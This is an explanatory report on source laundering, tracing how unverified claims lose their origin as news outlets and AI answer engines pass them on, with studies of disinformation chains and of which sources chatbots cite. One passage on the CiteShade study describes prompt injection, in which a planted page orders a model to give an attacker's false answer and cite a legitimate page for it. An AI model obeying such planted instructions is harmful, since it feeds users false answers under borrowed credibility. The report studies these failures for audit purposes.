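# Source laundering in AI summaries and how to audit for it

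## What is source laundering, and what does an AI summarizer do with its sources?

Source laundering happens when people or machines pass on a claim but drop or replace its weak origin, so that it appears to come from a more reliable source. For example, one anonymous person posts a rumour on a social network, and a national newspaper later attributes it to "local media". Readers may then trust the rumour because they trust the newspaper. The claim has lost its provenance and its verification status. Provenance is the record of where a claim first appeared and who passed it on. Verification status is a statement, given with the claim, of whether anyone has checked it, and who.

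The pattern is older than the internet, but it now also concerns the makers and users of answer engines, which are AI systems that search for documents and write one answer from them. Examples include Google's AI Overviews and chatbots with web search. Someone who asks an answer engine a question gets a few fluent sentences and some links, and may never open the linked pages.

### The Norbury water plant

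The town of Norbury in the following example, with its water plant, its rumour and its news outlets, is an invention.

1. An anonymous account on a social network posts that the Norbury water plant is contaminated.
2. Site A, a small news site, runs the claim with the words "according to a post".
3. Site B takes the story from A and changes the attribution to "reports say".
4. Regional paper C publishes the claim and cites B.
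5. National outlet D publishes it and cites "local media".
6. A resident asks a chatbot with web search about the water, and the chatbot answers that several outlets report contamination.

Hardly any sentence in this chain is false, which makes the chain awkward to criticize. There was a post, and C did take the story from B. The plurals in "reports say" and "local media" are loose, since each stands for a single item, but four outlets have published the claim by the time the resident asks. The chatbot's answer is therefore accurate about the number of outlets but badly misleading about the evidence. Sources are independent when they learned of a claim separately, without copying each other or a common origin. By that standard, the claim about Norbury has one source. Nobody at the four outlets has phoned the water company, and no outlet after site A tells readers that the story began with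 a post.

The water in the example may or may not be contaminated. The account may belong to a plant worker who saw a bad test result and feared for her job, or to someone who misread a notice about routine maintenance or wanted to frighten people. The chain from A to the chatbot is the same in each case, so source laundering can happen without anyone lying or intending it. If the water is contaminated, the resident ends up with a true belief on grounds that do not support it, and cannot tell it from the next rumour that travels by the same route.

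### The older idea of information laundering

Media researchers have an older and broader term, information laundering, for the movement of claims from dubious sources into accepted ones, often on purpose. The communication scholar Adam Klein developed a theory of it in 2012, after studying how white supremacist groups used the web. He focused on the routes hate speech takes, while others had concentrated on its content. Korta (2018), in *Fake News, Conspiracy Theories, and Lies*, describes these routes in detail. The theory has four domains: search engines, news sites, political blogs and social networks. Racist material starts on a hate site, which may look like a research institute's site. A search engine lists it among ordinary pages, a blogger links to it, readers share the blog, and a journalist takes up the talking point. The material gains a little credibility at every stage. Klein's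 examples include Holocaust denial and the "birther" claims about Barack Obama. Klein (2017), in *Hate Speech in the Information Age*, compares hate speech to an illegitimate currency that search engines, blogs and social networks can "unwittingly" convert into accepted knowledge, so only the people who start the process need to intend it.

Korta, an intelligence supervisor who wrote her master's thesis on the subject, extended the comparison with money laundering by borrowing its three phases. In placement, someone puts the claim into circulation; in layering, it passes through enough hands to hide where it came from; in integration, it becomes part of public discussion. In the Norbury case, the post is the placement, outlets A to D are the layers, and the chatbot's answer is part of the integration. Korta's account is inconsistent about whether the claim must be false. She writes that a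 well-crafted narrative can spread this way "whether true or false", yet defines information laundering as the normalizing of false or extremely biased information, which would exclude the plant worker's accurate warning.

The sociologist Noah Arjomand offers a more useful measure in *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*. He defines the "dirtiness" of a claim as how far readers would change their view of it if they could see where it came from. The measure doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, and one could in principle test it by showing some readers the Norbury story with the anonymous post at the top and others the story as D ran it. Arjomand also objects that Klein needlessly tied the concept to the internet. He recalls a 1972 story about CIA plots to assassinate Indira Gandhi, which Soviet intelligence got into a respected Kuwaiti daily and three leading Indian newspapers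 reprinted from there. He places such operations on the same scale as "churnalism", the light rewriting of press releases and wire copy that outlets pass off as their own reporting. Besides dirtiness, his scale has an axis that runs from knowing conspirators to unwitting accomplices.

Some researchers prefer a narrower concept. Carrasco Rodríguez (2020), in *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, treats information laundering as a stratagem of hostile actors and traces 32 cases of Kremlin influence through 570 actors. She allows that the first distortion may be accidental and that some outlets in the chain do not know what they are taking part in. But she requires that the information itself change, and she calls plain sharing "source magnification", a rise in the number of outlets that carry a claim. Her definition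 would exclude the Norbury case, where the claim about the plant stays the same from the first post to the last answer and only the attribution changes. That boundary is sensible for someone looking for influence campaigns, but the attribution matters most to a resident deciding whether to drink the water.

The closest idea to that loss is "attribution decay", which Wilbur (2026) defines in *Blurring the Source* as the gradual weakening of cues to a claim's source through repetition and the merging of outlets. Wilbur, a former US Army information operations officer, scored 200 Kremlin-aligned articles from 2022 to 2025 for vague or circular attribution, such as unnamed "Western experts". About 56 per cent showed it to a moderate or strong degree. The rest had clear sourcing, and most were short dispatches that quoted official statements.

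The percentage is weak evidence about Russian state media in general, because Wilbur chose articles whose attribution was suited to coding. He also scored finished texts one at a time and did not follow any claim from outlet to outlet, so he inferred the decay rather than observing it. He reads the blurring as deliberate, which is plausible for propaganda, but the texts alone can hardly show why a name is missing. The concept doesn't depend on intent, so Site B's "reports say" is attribution decay whether its editor was careless, hurried or malicious.

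### Hallucination, prompt injection and circular reporting

Source laundering is easy to confuse with hallucination, in which the model generates a claim that no source contains. The Decoder's *Media personalities stumble as ChatGPT invents presidential pardon history* recounts how, in December 2024, the television commentator Ana Navarro-Cárdenas repeated a false story about a presidential pardon and, when other users corrected her, told them to take it up with ChatGPT. The claim came from the model itself, so there was no weak source to hide. But a hallucination can later be laundered. Once a commentator has repeated it, reporters can pass it on like any other rumour, and readers no longer see that it came from a chatbot.

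Prompt injection depends on instructions. Someone plants a command in a document, and a model given the document to summarize carries it out. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) traces this weakness to systems that do not reliably separate data from instructions. *CiteShade* (2026) includes a case that comes close to laundering, in which a test question asks which actor appeared in a certain set of films. The right answer is Ryan Phillippe, and the attacker's is Colin Farrell. In one variant, a planted page orders the model to give the attacker's answer and cite a different, legitimate page for it. Other variants only assert that the false answer is correct, which makes them harder to distinguish from source laundering, since the Norbury outlets contain no instructions either.

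Circular reporting, in the strict sense, is a loop in which sources cite each other. Carrasco Rodríguez describes networks of deceptive websites that endorse one another, which she calls Potemkin villages. The Norbury chain runs one way, from the post to the chatbot. It would become a loop if site A updated its story to add that national media were now reporting contamination.

Many writers use the term more loosely, for any set of reports that trace back to one source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), a test of AI research agents, uses it this way for the fictional town of Veramoor. Every page about the town gives 1204 as its founding year, and every page depends on one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered that the date was widely documented, while Anthropic's Claude Opus traced it to a single anonymous guess. Jiao and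 colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini's mistake is neither a hallucination, since the date may be right, nor a failure of retrieval, since the forum post was among the pages the model received.

The terminology in this field is unsettled. Jiao and colleagues call the failure they study "source-dependence citation laundering" and note that another benchmark uses "citation laundering" for citing a relevant passage that is too weak to support the claim. Kasneci and Kasneci use "legitimacy laundering" for cases where retrieved documents make a conclusion seem authoritative though their text does not justify it, and "uncertainty laundering" for cases where weakly supported output becomes a polished document that no longer shows its uncertainty. Only the first of these four terms concerns where a claim originated.

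### From the question to the cited answer

Most answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and places them in the model's input, and the model generates text from them. Developers use it largely to reduce hallucination. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that it spreads the risk across retrieval, ranking, synthesis and presentation rather than removing it. Tracing the resident's question through these stages shows where the anonymous post can disappear.

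The process begins when the resident asks whether the Norbury water is contaminated and the system turns the question into one or more search strings. The system has no sources yet, so it cannot lose their provenance, but the wording of the question already skews the results. The word "contaminated" matches the four news stories far better than the water company's table of routine test results. A question that assumes the claim is true, such as when the water will be safe again, skews the results further. On the day of a rumour about a small town, there may be few other pages to find. Researchers call a search for which little reliable material exists a data void.

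Retrieval returns candidate pages, each with an address, a title, usually a date, and its text. This is the system's best chance to work out the origin, because the addresses distinguish A from D, the dates could put the stories in order, and a hyperlink in C may lead to B. If the software then reduces the pages to plain text, it loses the links. The post itself may be missing because the search index does not cover the social network or because the account's owner has deleted it, and no later step can recover it. Outsiders can see little of how a system chooses pages. EU DisinfoLab, which monitors disinformation, describes a study in which the Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation put 675 queries to five AI systems in Germany. The study criticized the lack of transparency in how the systems select sources, and occasionally found private blogs and social media content among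 the results. An anonymous post can therefore also enter an answer directly, without a newspaper reporting it first.

Ranking orders the candidates by expected relevance. Korta notes that ordinary search engines favour popular and fresh pages. A popular national outlet with the latest version of the story meets both criteria, so D is likely to come first and site A last, if A is included at all. Yet A is the only outlet whose text mentions a post. Ranking can therefore favour the copy furthest from the origin, even though no one designed it to. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, state-backed propaganda outlets deliberately imitate legitimate media and tailor their laundering to search engines, often to get false claims into AI models.

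Since a model's input has limited room, the system next cuts the pages into passages and keeps those that best match the question. D's opening paragraph is a strong match because it contains "Norbury", "water" and "contaminated". If D had added lower down that the water company had not yet commented, that sentence would match less well and might be left out, so the model's input would not show that the claim was unconfirmed. The model may also receive very little information about each source. In the experiments of *CiteShade*, it receives a number, a label for the type of source, a title and the text. The label can mark a page as news but can't show that its reporter copied the story from site B.

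When the model combines the passages into one answer, the claim and its attributions have to share limited space. The model shortens "Local media report" from D and "reports say" from B to "several outlets report", or drops them. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) demonstrates this compression in AI memory tools, which rewrite conversations into short notes for later use. The rewriting removed both the source of a tentative remark and its tentative wording, and the AI agent that later used the note responded more to its confident tone than to its source.

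Telling a model to ignore a weak source does not reliably help. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable document together and told them to ignore the unreliable one, but none kept it out of their summaries entirely. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Pacific Sun's *A Summary Judgement of Chatbots, Search Engine Overviews and Other BS* reports that the Munich Regional Court held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews in a preliminary ruling in June 2026. In deciding whose statements these were, the court found that the feature had misinterpreted web material and produced "independent, new, and substantial statements". The chatbot's sentence about Norbury doesn't misinterpret its sources, so it is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply.

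The last step is attaching citations. In some systems the model writes the source numbers as it generates the text, and in others separate software matches finished sentences to pages. Checkers usually split the answer into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check one at a time. A claim is supported if the text of its cited source backs it up. A citation is faithful if the source supports the claim and also influenced what the model wrote. Influence is harder to establish than support, and researchers test for the two separately. Suppose the chatbot cites C and D, which both contain the claim and both shaped its answer. The claim is supported and the citations are faithful, but the answer still doesn't show the anonymous post. An audit is a systematic test of a system's inputs and outputs against stated criteria, done by its operator or by outsiders. An audit that checked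 only for support would find nothing wrong here.

A caveat near a citation can repair some of this. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) sorts cited sources into "clear", which the answer cites without reservation, and "flagged", which have a caveat nearby, for instance that the information is unconfirmed or that no other source supports it. If an answer cited D and added that the report seems to go back to a single unverified post, D would be flagged, and the resident would know roughly how strong the evidence was. If D is clear, a later correction may not reach the resident at all. D can amend its story, but, as Lawfare observes of false claims in chatbot answers, there is no post to flag, and neither consumers nor most misinformation specialists can trace the repetition.

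## How do unverified social posts get into mainstream news?

People had already spread the rumour from an anonymous account to a national outlet by the time the Norbury resident questioned a chatbot. Korta borrowed three stages from money laundering (placement, layering and integration) that help explain how this was possible.

Planting a false story once required a cooperative editor or a newspaper of one's own. In 1983 the KGB used the *Patriot*, an Indian paper it had created some years earlier, to print a letter in which a supposed American scientist claimed that the AIDS virus came from Fort Detrick, a US research site. Later KGB propaganda cited the letter as its source. Today a social media account is enough. Linvill and Warren (2023) note in *Infektion's Evolution* that recent campaigns have planted stories through fake accounts.

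Layering works partly through repetition, which makes a claim seem credible whether or not anyone has checked it. Each site that repeats the claim only needs to look slightly more like a newspaper than the one before it.

Integration usually depends on credible outlets endorsing the claim, and Lawfare calls it the hardest stage. Operation Denver, the KGB's AIDS campaign, took years to get from placement to integration in Western communities, but Lawfare reports that Russia has since cut the time to days or even hours. The comparison with money laundering is weakest at this stage, because a bank that handles dirty money can face prosecution and employs staff to look for it, while a newsroom that reprints a rumour usually breaks only its own rules. How easily a claim gets through therefore depends largely on newsroom habits.

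### Quoting posts as public opinion

The best-documented of these habits is quoting social media posts as a sample of public opinion. *The Twitter Exploit*, a 2018 report by the Social Media and Democracy Research Group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examined this through the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organization that ran social media accounts under false American identities. The researchers started with a list of 2,752 accounts with suspected links to the IRA, which Twitter had given to the US Congress. They identified the 100 accounts on it that were retweeted most in a one per cent sample of Twitter from October 2016, then searched 33 major news outlets for those names from January 2015 to September 2017. They found 116 articles that embedded or cited IRA posts, in 32 of the 33 outlets.

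Although 32 of the 33 outlets had at least one of the 116 articles, half of those 32 had only one. HuffPost, the Daily Caller and the Blaze, which are online outlets with a clear political leaning, had 42 between them. The researchers present the study as one of US news, but eight of the articles came from British titles and seven from Russia Today, which is the Russian state's own broadcaster and so not a case of infiltration. The researchers call the 116 articles a "tiny fraction" of what these outlets published in the period.

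The articles used the tweets as opinion in about two cases out of three. For example, NPR embedded a tweet from the IRA's invented American "Jenna Abrams" as one of two examples of anger at Senator Bernie Sanders for buying a holiday home. Only seven articles passed on information that the researchers identified as false, but in 14 articles an IRA tweet was the only source. One of these 14, in the Daily Caller, described a children's colouring book supposedly published by the Islamic State, and the researchers could not establish whether the book exists. "Abrams" also spread a false story that CNN had broadcast half an hour of pornography in the Boston area, and some outlets ran it, apparently without asking CNN.

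Some of the same researchers looked more closely at the opinion pieces. *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing* (Lukito, Suk and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the embedded IRA tweets served as vox populi, or "voice of the people". In these cases, the article quoted the tweet for its opinion, presented it as coming from an everyday user, and grouped it with other tweets to represent public sentiment.

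Quoting tweets as opinions gets around routine fact-checking. An editor can confirm that someone posted the comment, and an opinion can't be false in the way a factual report can. That leaves the question of who holds the opinion, which outlets seldom checked. The Wisconsin group advises journalists to contact the people they quote, including outside Twitter.

Unlike in the Norbury case, readers of the NPR story could see the account's name, but the identity behind it was false from the start. After Twitter exposed the accounts, about 12 per cent of the articles gained a notice to readers, another 14 per cent lost the tweet without any explanation, and the remaining 74 per cent stayed as they were. The Washington Post openly replaced an IRA tweet in a story about a photograph of a Muslim woman that far-right users had turned against her. It added an editor's note and substituted a tweet by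 the white supremacist Richard Spencer that contained the same photograph. Readers of the articles with unexplained deletions can no longer discover that they once included a tweet from a Russian account.

### Rewriting without calling

The second habit is rewriting another outlet's story without contacting anyone in it. The fullest study of this, though now old, is Craig Silverman's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (2015), a report for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Silverman analysed over 1,500 news articles about more than 100 online rumours that circulated between August and December 2014. Many sites did little or no checking and instead linked to other media reports, which often cited only further media reports. The chain often ended at a social media post or a thinly sourced claim from a person or organization.

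Silverman also found that an article's text might hedge with "reportedly" or "claims" while its headline declared the rumour true. Outlets were inconsistent about following up, which he links to how little work they had put into the original story. A rewrite is quick to produce and brings the most traffic while the rumour is new, so the writer moves on to the next one. Outlets with higher standards tended not to repeat the rumour, but they generally didn't correct it either, so readers who searched for it were left with the weaker sites.

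Silverman doesn't conclude that journalists should ignore rumours. In autumn 2014, during the Ebola outbreak, a WhatsApp message listed British hospitals supposedly treating Ebola patients, though Britain had no confirmed cases. That October the New York Post, citing unnamed sources, correctly reported that a doctor back from Guinea had been rushed to a New York hospital as a possible case. From the texts alone, a reader could hardly have told which to believe.

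His evidence shows how outlets treated the rumours they chose to cover, but not how much of the news consisted of such rumours. It also describes online newsrooms of 2014, many of which were chasing clicks and shares on social media. The chains he describes were made of links, so a patient reader could click back to the tweet. Site B's "reports say" in the Norbury example is harder to trace because it gives no link or name. A reader has to search for the earlier story and can't be sure of having found the right one.

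### A rare-earths story from November 2025

The same habits show up in a recent case where someone appears to have paid for the chain of coverage. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, investigated a story about Myanmar's rare earths, metals used in electric vehicles and weapons, with the journalists Emily Fishbein and Jauman Naw. The story alleged that India was secretly arming the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force in northern Myanmar, and planning a 365-kilometre road to carry the metals out. The investigators found no evidence for either claim.

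| Date | Outlet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Tech Bullion | Published the story as an "exclusive investigation", among marketing guides and profiles of chief executives |
| 19 November | Digital Journal | Republished it with credit to a press-release network |
| 20 November | Daily Silicon Valley | Republished it |
| 24 November | Silicon Valley Times | Ran a reworded version with different quotes |
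| 26 November | Big News Network | Ran a similar version with credit to a press-release site |
| 2–10 December | X and Facebook accounts, mostly based in Pakistan | Shared the articles in coordinated waves |
| 13 December | CNI Myanmar | Published it in Burmese and cited Silicon Valley Times |
| 14 December | Eleven Media Group, one of the largest Burmese-language outlets | Republished it, with the same source |
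| 14 December | Ukhrul Times (Manipur, India) and myanmar.com | Published English versions, with the same source |

The five November sites all sell or offer content promotion. An online marketplace advertised a guest article on Silicon Valley Times for $92, and the head of Big News Network told the investigators that a freelancer had supplied the story as a paid guest post. Some of the sites are also connected. Daily Silicon Valley and Silicon Valley Times share hosting and seem to belong to a brother and sister, and the head of Big News Network is listed as an author at Tech Bullion.

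The story was partly true, which probably helped it spread. Reuters had reported that an Indian state company sent a team to Kachin State in December 2024 and later discussed rare earths with people there. The fabricated parts built on this reporting with claims that few readers could check.

As far as the investigators could tell, none of the regional newsrooms contacted the Indian embassy or the Kachin organization. The Ukhrul Times's later version was more careful than those before it, since it included the embassy's denial, taken from another outlet's report. When the investigators wrote to all nine sites, none produced evidence, and three, including Tech Bullion, deleted the article. Eleven Media's citation now leads to Silicon Valley Times, the fourth site in the chain, where nothing shows that the story began elsewhere.

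The story began as a paid article and the social media posts came two weeks later, so it doesn't fit the usual picture of a rumour that rises from social media. Alt News counted 78 accounts on X that shared it, at least 59 of them in a single wave on 2 December. Regional newsrooms published after these waves of posts, but nobody has shown that they found the story through them. The last part of the investigation, also published as the Pulitzer Center's *The Amplification Machine* (2026), lists four possible originators, including networks that favour Pakistan, China or Myanmar's military, but identifies none as responsible.

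### Fabricated stories and repackaged records

Linvill and Warren, who direct the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, use "narrative laundering" for campaigns that hide the origin of false or misleading stories. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'* summarizes their main example. In October 2023 the Nigerian news site The Nation reported that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery and got a sales employee fired. Other African news sites also carried the fabricated story. Linvill and Warren connect the same Russia-linked campaign to at least twelve invented stories, which had varying success. They consider its shortcut through the third stage new. The campaign used AI to help build entire news sites, so it could publish a story on a site that looked like an established outlet without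 having to persuade a real one.

Claims about the US Agency for International Development (USAID) took another route in February 2025, since much of the material was genuine. Allauigan, Chi and colleagues, who investigated the episode for the Philippine outlet PressOne.PH and its partners, trace the claims to a WikiLeaks thread of 8 February that presented USAID as a tool for controlling foreign media, largely on the basis of old or public material. By the end of March, 48 web articles with similarly worded headlines had cited the thread, from Infowars to Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu. These articles named their source but left out that the "revelations" were mostly public records, such as grant totals from a government spending website. Allauigan and colleagues chose their 291 social media posts for engagement and relevance, so their figures don't describe the whole debate. They also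 had a stake in it, because a project of the media charity Internews, itself a target of the claims, made their report possible.

### Accurate stories with misleading uses

Content also moves in the other direction, from mainstream news to social media. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) studied the tweets of a panel of more than 1.6 million US Twitter users between May 2018 and November 2021. They looked for articles from reliable outlets that the same people shared alongside articles from "fake news" sites, adjusting for each article's popularity. Software then reduced the texts to simple narratives of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people". Narratives typical of misinformation were significantly more common in these co-shared articles than in other articles from the same reliable outlets, even after the researchers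 accounted for the politics of the two audiences.

The study's leading illustration is a Washington Post headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths", which the Post later changed. The headline was true, but it was useful to anyone who wanted to argue that the vaccines didn't work. If 90 of every 100 people are vaccinated and an unvaccinated person is five times as likely to die, there will be 50 deaths among the unvaccinated for every 90 among the vaccinated. Most of the dead will be vaccinated even though the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 80%. The article dates from November 2022, a year after the study's stated data period ends, so it is better read as an illustration than as one of the results.

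A misleading post can link to a careful article with its provenance intact. If the Norbury paper accurately reported that the plant had closed a filter for maintenance, a user could post the story as proof of contamination, and anyone who checked would find a real newspaper. The method measures which articles are shared together, so it can't show that any particular user meant to mislead. Some people who read unreliable sites may just have found the Post's headline interesting.

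### How common is the path?

Most of this evidence comes from cases that researchers picked because the claims had reached mainstream news. Two studies from 2025 come closer to a measurement.

Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, collected 29 million articles published by 4,076 news sites between January 2022 and July 2023. They sorted the sites by their reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a monitoring website, and grouped the articles into about 146,000 stories. They then used an algorithm called NETINF to infer which sites had copied which. It looks for the network of influence that best explains the dates on which sites covered each story, assuming that each site learned of a story from exactly one other.

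Of the stories that reliable sites appeared to have copied from somewhere, about 10 per cent came from unreliable sites and 60 per cent from other reliable ones. The share from unreliable sites rose to 44 per cent for the 6,762 stories in which unreliable sites had published more of the articles than either other group. These were fewer than one story in twenty, and the share was higher partly because they were selected as stories that unreliable sites were already covering most. Reliable sites took nearly eight days longer than average to pick up a story from an unreliable site.

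The 10 per cent figure is probably too high an estimate of laundering. The average delay between a story's appearance on one site and its supposed copy on another was 38 days, which seems long for copying a news item and suggests that many of the "stories" are broad, long-running topics. The label "unreliable" applies to the site, so a story from it may still be true. In the 6,762 stories, the most common source for reliable sites was the Daily Mail, a tabloid with many reporters of its own, followed by abovetopsecret.com, a conspiracy-theory forum. Forum users often paste in news from elsewhere, so the algorithm may have mistaken an early thread for a story's origin. In anti-vaccine coverage, the reliable site that appeared to be most influenced by others was Science-Based Medicine, which often quotes anti-vaccine claims when reporting on them.

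The figure could also be too low, because Hanley and colleagues tracked only news sites, not social media. If two reliable outlets took a claim from the same post on X, the algorithm would at best record one as copying the other, and the post would not appear in the data.

*Link by link* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, traces a route that begins with social posts. The Pravda network is a group of roughly 90 Russia-aligned websites that mainly republish posts from pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram. ISD found 919 other sites that linked to the network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025, and examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English. Of those pages, 81 per cent treated the Pravda article as credible and didn't disclose where it came from. Only 3 per cent explained that it belonged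 to an influence operation. Most of the sites published commentary, but those that treated the links as credible included The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes.

These percentages describe only pages that had already linked to the network. ISD doesn't report how many articles the same sites published without such a link, a number that must be very large for The Atlantic or Politico. ISD also calls the pages that exposed the network less popular, with roughly 9,500 engagements on social media against more than 22,000 for the pages that treated it as credible. But there were only about nine exposing pages (3 per cent of 303), compared with about 245 that treated the network as credible (81 per cent). If the engagement figures are totals, as they appear to be, the exposing pages drew around ten times as much engagement each, on average.

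ISD's method can only find pages that contain a link, which matters for Norbury. It would miss an outlet that took a claim from the Pravda network and wrote "reports say" without linking to the source. Neither study follows a random sample of unverified posts to see how many reach a newsroom. The chance that a given rumour does so is therefore unknown, and it may well be small, since reliable sites still took most of their copied stories from one another.

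## Which sources do AI answer engines choose, and how much do they trust them?

An answer engine decides which pages to cite and how much to rely on their content. Researchers have studied the first decision much more than the second, usually by looking up a reliability rating for each cited website.

### Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026

AI Overviews are the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the queries trending on Google in the United States from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and used software to enter each one into a fresh browser. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7 per cent) produced an Overview, but the rate was 64.7 per cent for queries phrased as questions. The sample includes only trending queries, more than half of them about sport, so it is a poor guide to everything Americans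 look up.

Google's stated policy is to hold back Overviews on "rapidly evolving" topics, which ought to include a contamination scare. The evidence that it does so is mixed. Only 7.5 per cent of queries about politics produced an Overview, but the rate across all queries rose to 32.1 per cent on 2 April, when NASA launched its Artemis II Moon mission.

Xu and colleagues rated the sources using PC1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.0, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The websites that the Overviews cited averaged 0.732, and the links on the first page of results for the same queries averaged 0.611.

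That lead depends heavily on what counts as the first page. A page averaged about 32 links, and half led to platforms for user posts, such as YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. These platforms made up only 14.2 per cent of the Overviews' citations, and Reddit less than 1 per cent. Since few people read 32 links, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the top links alone.

| First-page links included | Average score of Overview citations | Average score of first-page links |
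|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The first search result was, on average, slightly more reliable than the sites the Overview cited. Every gap in the table except the last is small. The scores are also incomplete, because about 40 per cent of the Overviews' citations and just over half of the first-page links had no rating.

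Google describes the citations as coming from "top web results", but 29.8 per cent of the cited domains appeared nowhere on the first page. These sources scored slightly better than the citations that did appear there (0.757 against 0.724), and far fewer of them were social media posts. Google evidently uses different criteria to select sources for the summary than to rank the page, and it doesn't publish either set.

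Xu and colleagues then checked whether the cited pages supported the Overviews. A language model split them into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for that Overview. It judged 89.0 per cent of the claims supported and 11.0 per cent unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0 per cent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4 per cent. Two people re-checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

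The true share of unsupported claims is probably below 11 per cent, because the software did not read pages on social platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather answers also inflated the 11 per cent figure, since the forecast pages had often changed by the time the software read them. Source quality and claim support were largely independent, so citing better websites wouldn't by itself make the summaries more accurate.

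### An earlier study with the opposite result

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that Google's AI Overviews cite more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary search does. They ran the same set of about 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, eventually in 243 countries, and collected 2.8 million results. They took their credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts websites into a few broad bands.

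Xu and colleagues first suggest that the bands are too coarse, since a rigorous newspaper and a partisan one can fall in the same band. But when they rescored their data with the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, the Overviews still scored higher than the full first page. A third measure, which estimates a news site's reliability from the pattern of links between sites, showed no clear difference. The choice of ratings alone therefore can't explain the disagreement.

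The studies also differ in date, country and type of query. Aral and colleagues drew mostly on research collections of everyday questions, while Xu and colleagues used queries trending in the United States that day. The teams may also have compared the Overviews with different things. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews link to the thousand most visited websites more often than ordinary results do. In the 2026 data, ordinary results were more concentrated than Overviews: five websites received 47.0 per cent of first-page links and 20.0 per cent of Overview citations.

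Both findings can be true if "ordinary search" meant a different mix of links in each study. In 2026, half of the first-page links went to very popular social platforms, so an Overview could hardly have relied on popular sites more. Questions about sport and celebrities may bring up more social media posts than encyclopaedic questions do, or the two teams may have counted different parts of the page. If the ordinary results in the earlier study resembled the first few links in the later one, much of the contradiction disappears, because the Overviews have no lead over those links.

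Aral and colleagues also counted how often an Overview cited any source. Google answered 1 per cent of queries about Covid with an Overview in 2024 and 66 per cent in 2025. Those Overviews showed references half the time, compared with 92 per cent for other subjects. When an Overview shows no references, readers can't see which pages it drew on, however good those pages are.

### Pages written by AI and imitation local news

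A rating describes a website, but AI may have written the cited page. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified about 16 per cent of the pages as AI-generated.

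AI-generated pages made up 27.8 per cent of the sources Copilot cited, 14.7 per cent of Gemini's, 9.4 per cent of Perplexity's and 7.3 per cent of ChatGPT's. These rates are probably underestimates, because the totals include pages whose text Allaham and Diakopoulos could not extract.

The detector's mistakes also mostly lower the 16 per cent figure. Pangram correctly classified all 200 human texts in a trial, but it missed 31 per cent of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. It is harder to tell how often Pangram wrongly flags ordinary web pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for a disclosure of AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none, which could mean that publishers conceal it or that some human writing resembles AI text.

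A page written by AI can still be accurate, and some of the flagged pages were in a US government archive of medical papers. The finding matters for provenance because a generated page may itself summarize other pages. For example, factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", was among the websites with the most flagged citations. When an answer engine cites it, one AI summary becomes evidence for another, and the reader is one step further from the original source.

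Some partisan websites look like local newspapers and hide who runs them. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested how chatbots handle such sites. Its analysts published the test in Politico on 25 September, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the results. Seven chatbots produced 168 answers to election prompts involving twelve of these sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2 per cent of the answers. The rate was 70.8 per cent for ChatGPT, 54.2 for both Copilot and Perplexity, 50 for Claude, 41.7 for Gemini, 37.5 for Meta AI and 29.2 for Grok.

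Only one of the 168 answers identified a site as partisan. In 7.7 per cent, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. A reader who sees a name such as The Alaska Independent might take it for a local paper, though American Independent Media is behind it.

NewsGuard sells source ratings, and its $4.95-a-month browser extension displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so the company profits if people worry about chatbots' sources. That doesn't invalidate the count, which anyone could repeat, but NewsGuard also chose the sites and the prompts. Because the prompts involved subjects these sites cover, the 48.2 per cent is probably higher than the rate for election questions in general. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so one answer changes its rate by about four percentage points.

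Reporters found similar behaviour with other sites that autumn. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post test of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide controlled by one man. ChatGPT cited it in 22 per cent of answers about the election and Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from non-profit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

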